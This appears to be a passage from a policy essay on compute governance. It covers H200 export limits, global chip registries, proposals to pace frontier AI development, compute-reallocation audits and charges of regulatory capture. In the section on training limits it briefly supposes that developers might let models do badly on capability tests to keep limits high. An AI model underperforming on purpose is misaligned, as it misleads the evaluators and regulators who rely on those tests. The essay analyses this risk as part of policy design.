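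Some clauses of the rule require more exact figures than others. Once memory is sold out, an error of a few percent in the total makes little difference to the diversion test. But the rule also limits exports of a product, measured in processing power, to half of the amount shipped for use in the United States. IFP estimates this limit at about 787,500 H200s, assuming that roughly half of the H100s and H200s sold were H200s and that three-quarters of those H200s went to the United States. The limit would be about 630,000 if H200s made up 40 percent of those sales, and 945,000 if they made up 60 percent. Nvidia knows the real share, so BIS would depend on its records.

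Nvidia could respond by selling more H200s cheaply in the United States, since every two sold there would permit one more export. An American developer that wanted to hold back Chinese rivals could ask for H200s at $27,000 without needing them, though BIS could discourage this by counting only orders with deposits. Nvidia could also book extra memory, so that its own US deliveries stayed on time while Google's or Amazon's slipped. To notice this, BIS would have to question TSMC and the memory makers as well as the applicant.

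### Registries and caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes much broader controls, called a "Compute Pause Button". A global registry would track chips, governments would set production quotas and restrict buyers, and limits built into chips would help prevent training runs above a set size.

A quota on chip production requires only the output of a few factories, which inspectors could probably count to within a percent or so. A limit on chip ownership also requires a record of every transfer, including rentals if the limit is meant to cover users. A limit on training runs requires the number of operations in each run, which is much harder to verify.

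The training limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it regularly, using capability tests to see when developers reach the same performance with less compute. This could recreate the Soviet ratchet. A developer that revealed a more efficient training method would lower everyone's limit, including its own, so developers would have a reason to hide their best methods or let models do badly on the tests. Companies that expected quotas on chip ownership to be based on past holdings would also buy chips early.

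More efficient algorithms also make caps harder to enforce. As backslashN notes, Plan A holds that governments could safely let companies publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. A run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 H100s about ten months at 40 percent of peak. If a run of that size can produce a model near the frontier, inspectors would have to watch many sites besides the largest.

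### Slowing development without a pause

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether.

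Under one of these speed limits, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Enforcing the waiting period takes very little accounting, because inspectors mainly need to know when the developer finished a model and when it first used that model for research. An error of a day would hardly matter. The definition of a new model matters much more, since a developer could make many small updates and claim that none of them counted. A capability test would not settle this reliably, because estimates for the newest models are too uncertain to show how much better each is than the one before.

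OpenAI's proposal for limits based partly on pretraining loss also sets a condition for crossing them. According to Kaplan, developers would first have to reach a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Auditors would therefore need a measure of that ability as well as of AI capability.

Another way to slow development is to limit the compute that goes into research. In September Anthropic proposed publishing how developers divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such an account could work. A company would log each job's chip type, hours and purpose, convert the hours into a common unit, and publish the share of compute used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, pacing reduces the share used for making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent.

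The hardest part would be deciding what counts as capabilities work. An experiment on monitoring AI may also produce a better model, and a company could describe it by whichever purpose helped the company stay within the limit. The company could also move research to an outside partner's chips. To check the labels, Dean and Larsen would have the company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. If a tenth of the compute in that class was mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time, but the auditors would still have to recognise it.

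Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, and that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities work might really use 26 percent. That would still be a large cut from 66 percent. But for a company with 1 million H100e, the same error could hide about seven training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. The account might therefore be accurate enough to slow research in general, but it couldn't rule out one forbidden run.

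### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning a company had shaped the rules for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar concern about the September essay. Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

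A limit on research could favour established companies even if its supporters were sincere. Suppose an established company and a newcomer have the same number of chips, which they use only for research and serving customers. The established company uses 40 percent for research and the newcomer uses 90 percent. A 20 percent limit on research would force the established company to find another use for a fifth of its chips, and the newcomer for 70 percent. Limiting every developer to the same number of H100e for research would burden small companies less.

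This somewhat supports Sacks's charge as a warning about design, but it is weak evidence about motives. Embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic too, and Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the September plan. A regulator could reduce the danger by publishing who would gain under each formula before choosing one.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability. Courts would not need a joint account of compute, since they would look at the harm a product had done. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. American legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026) expects in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could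 change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, even if the White House resists.

### Where the Soviet comparison breaks and where it holds

Several differences make an AI account easier than Gosplan's work, though rivalry between companies and states cuts both ways:

| | Soviet planning | AI compute | Effect on an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Thousands of factories | A few chip designers and manufacturers | Fewer reports to collect |
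| Prices | Set by the state | Rents rise when chips are short | Some evidence of scarcity |
| Outside estimates | Few that the public could see | Published by groups such as Epoch AI | False totals are easier to notice |
| Speed of data | One main planning round a year | Perhaps a report every two weeks | Errors can come to light sooner |
| Authority | One government | Rival companies and states | Nobody can order everyone to report |

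Market prices cover only part of AI compute. When Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its search engine, it makes an internal planning decision, and outsiders see no price. Rivalry gives companies a reason to expose one another's false figures, but also to keep their own secret. Fast data also has limits, because receiving logs every two weeks does not correct false entries.

The closest parallel with Soviet planning is the dependence on firms to report their own data. Even outside evaluators rely on what a company lets them see and publish, as METR did at Anthropic. BIS would likewise have to ask Nvidia for the prices, orders and stocks on which Nvidia's own licence depended.

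The choice of unit can also distort decisions, as it did when Soviet factories met targets set in tons or roubles. The export limit is based only on processing power, so it doesn't reflect the extra memory that makes an H200 more useful than an H100 for running large models.

The AI industry already has rationing without a government quota. According to IFP, Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's projected packaging output for 2026, and TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the capacity it requested. A government that allocated chips would therefore be changing private contracts and queues as well as a market.

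The companies that control these queues may be as reluctant to share information as the ministries that resisted OGAS. To judge one export licence application, BIS might need Nvidia's orders, TSMC's production schedule and the memory makers' contracts. BIS can refuse Nvidia a licence if the company withholds its figures, but it has much less power over a South Korean memory maker that won't disclose its orders.
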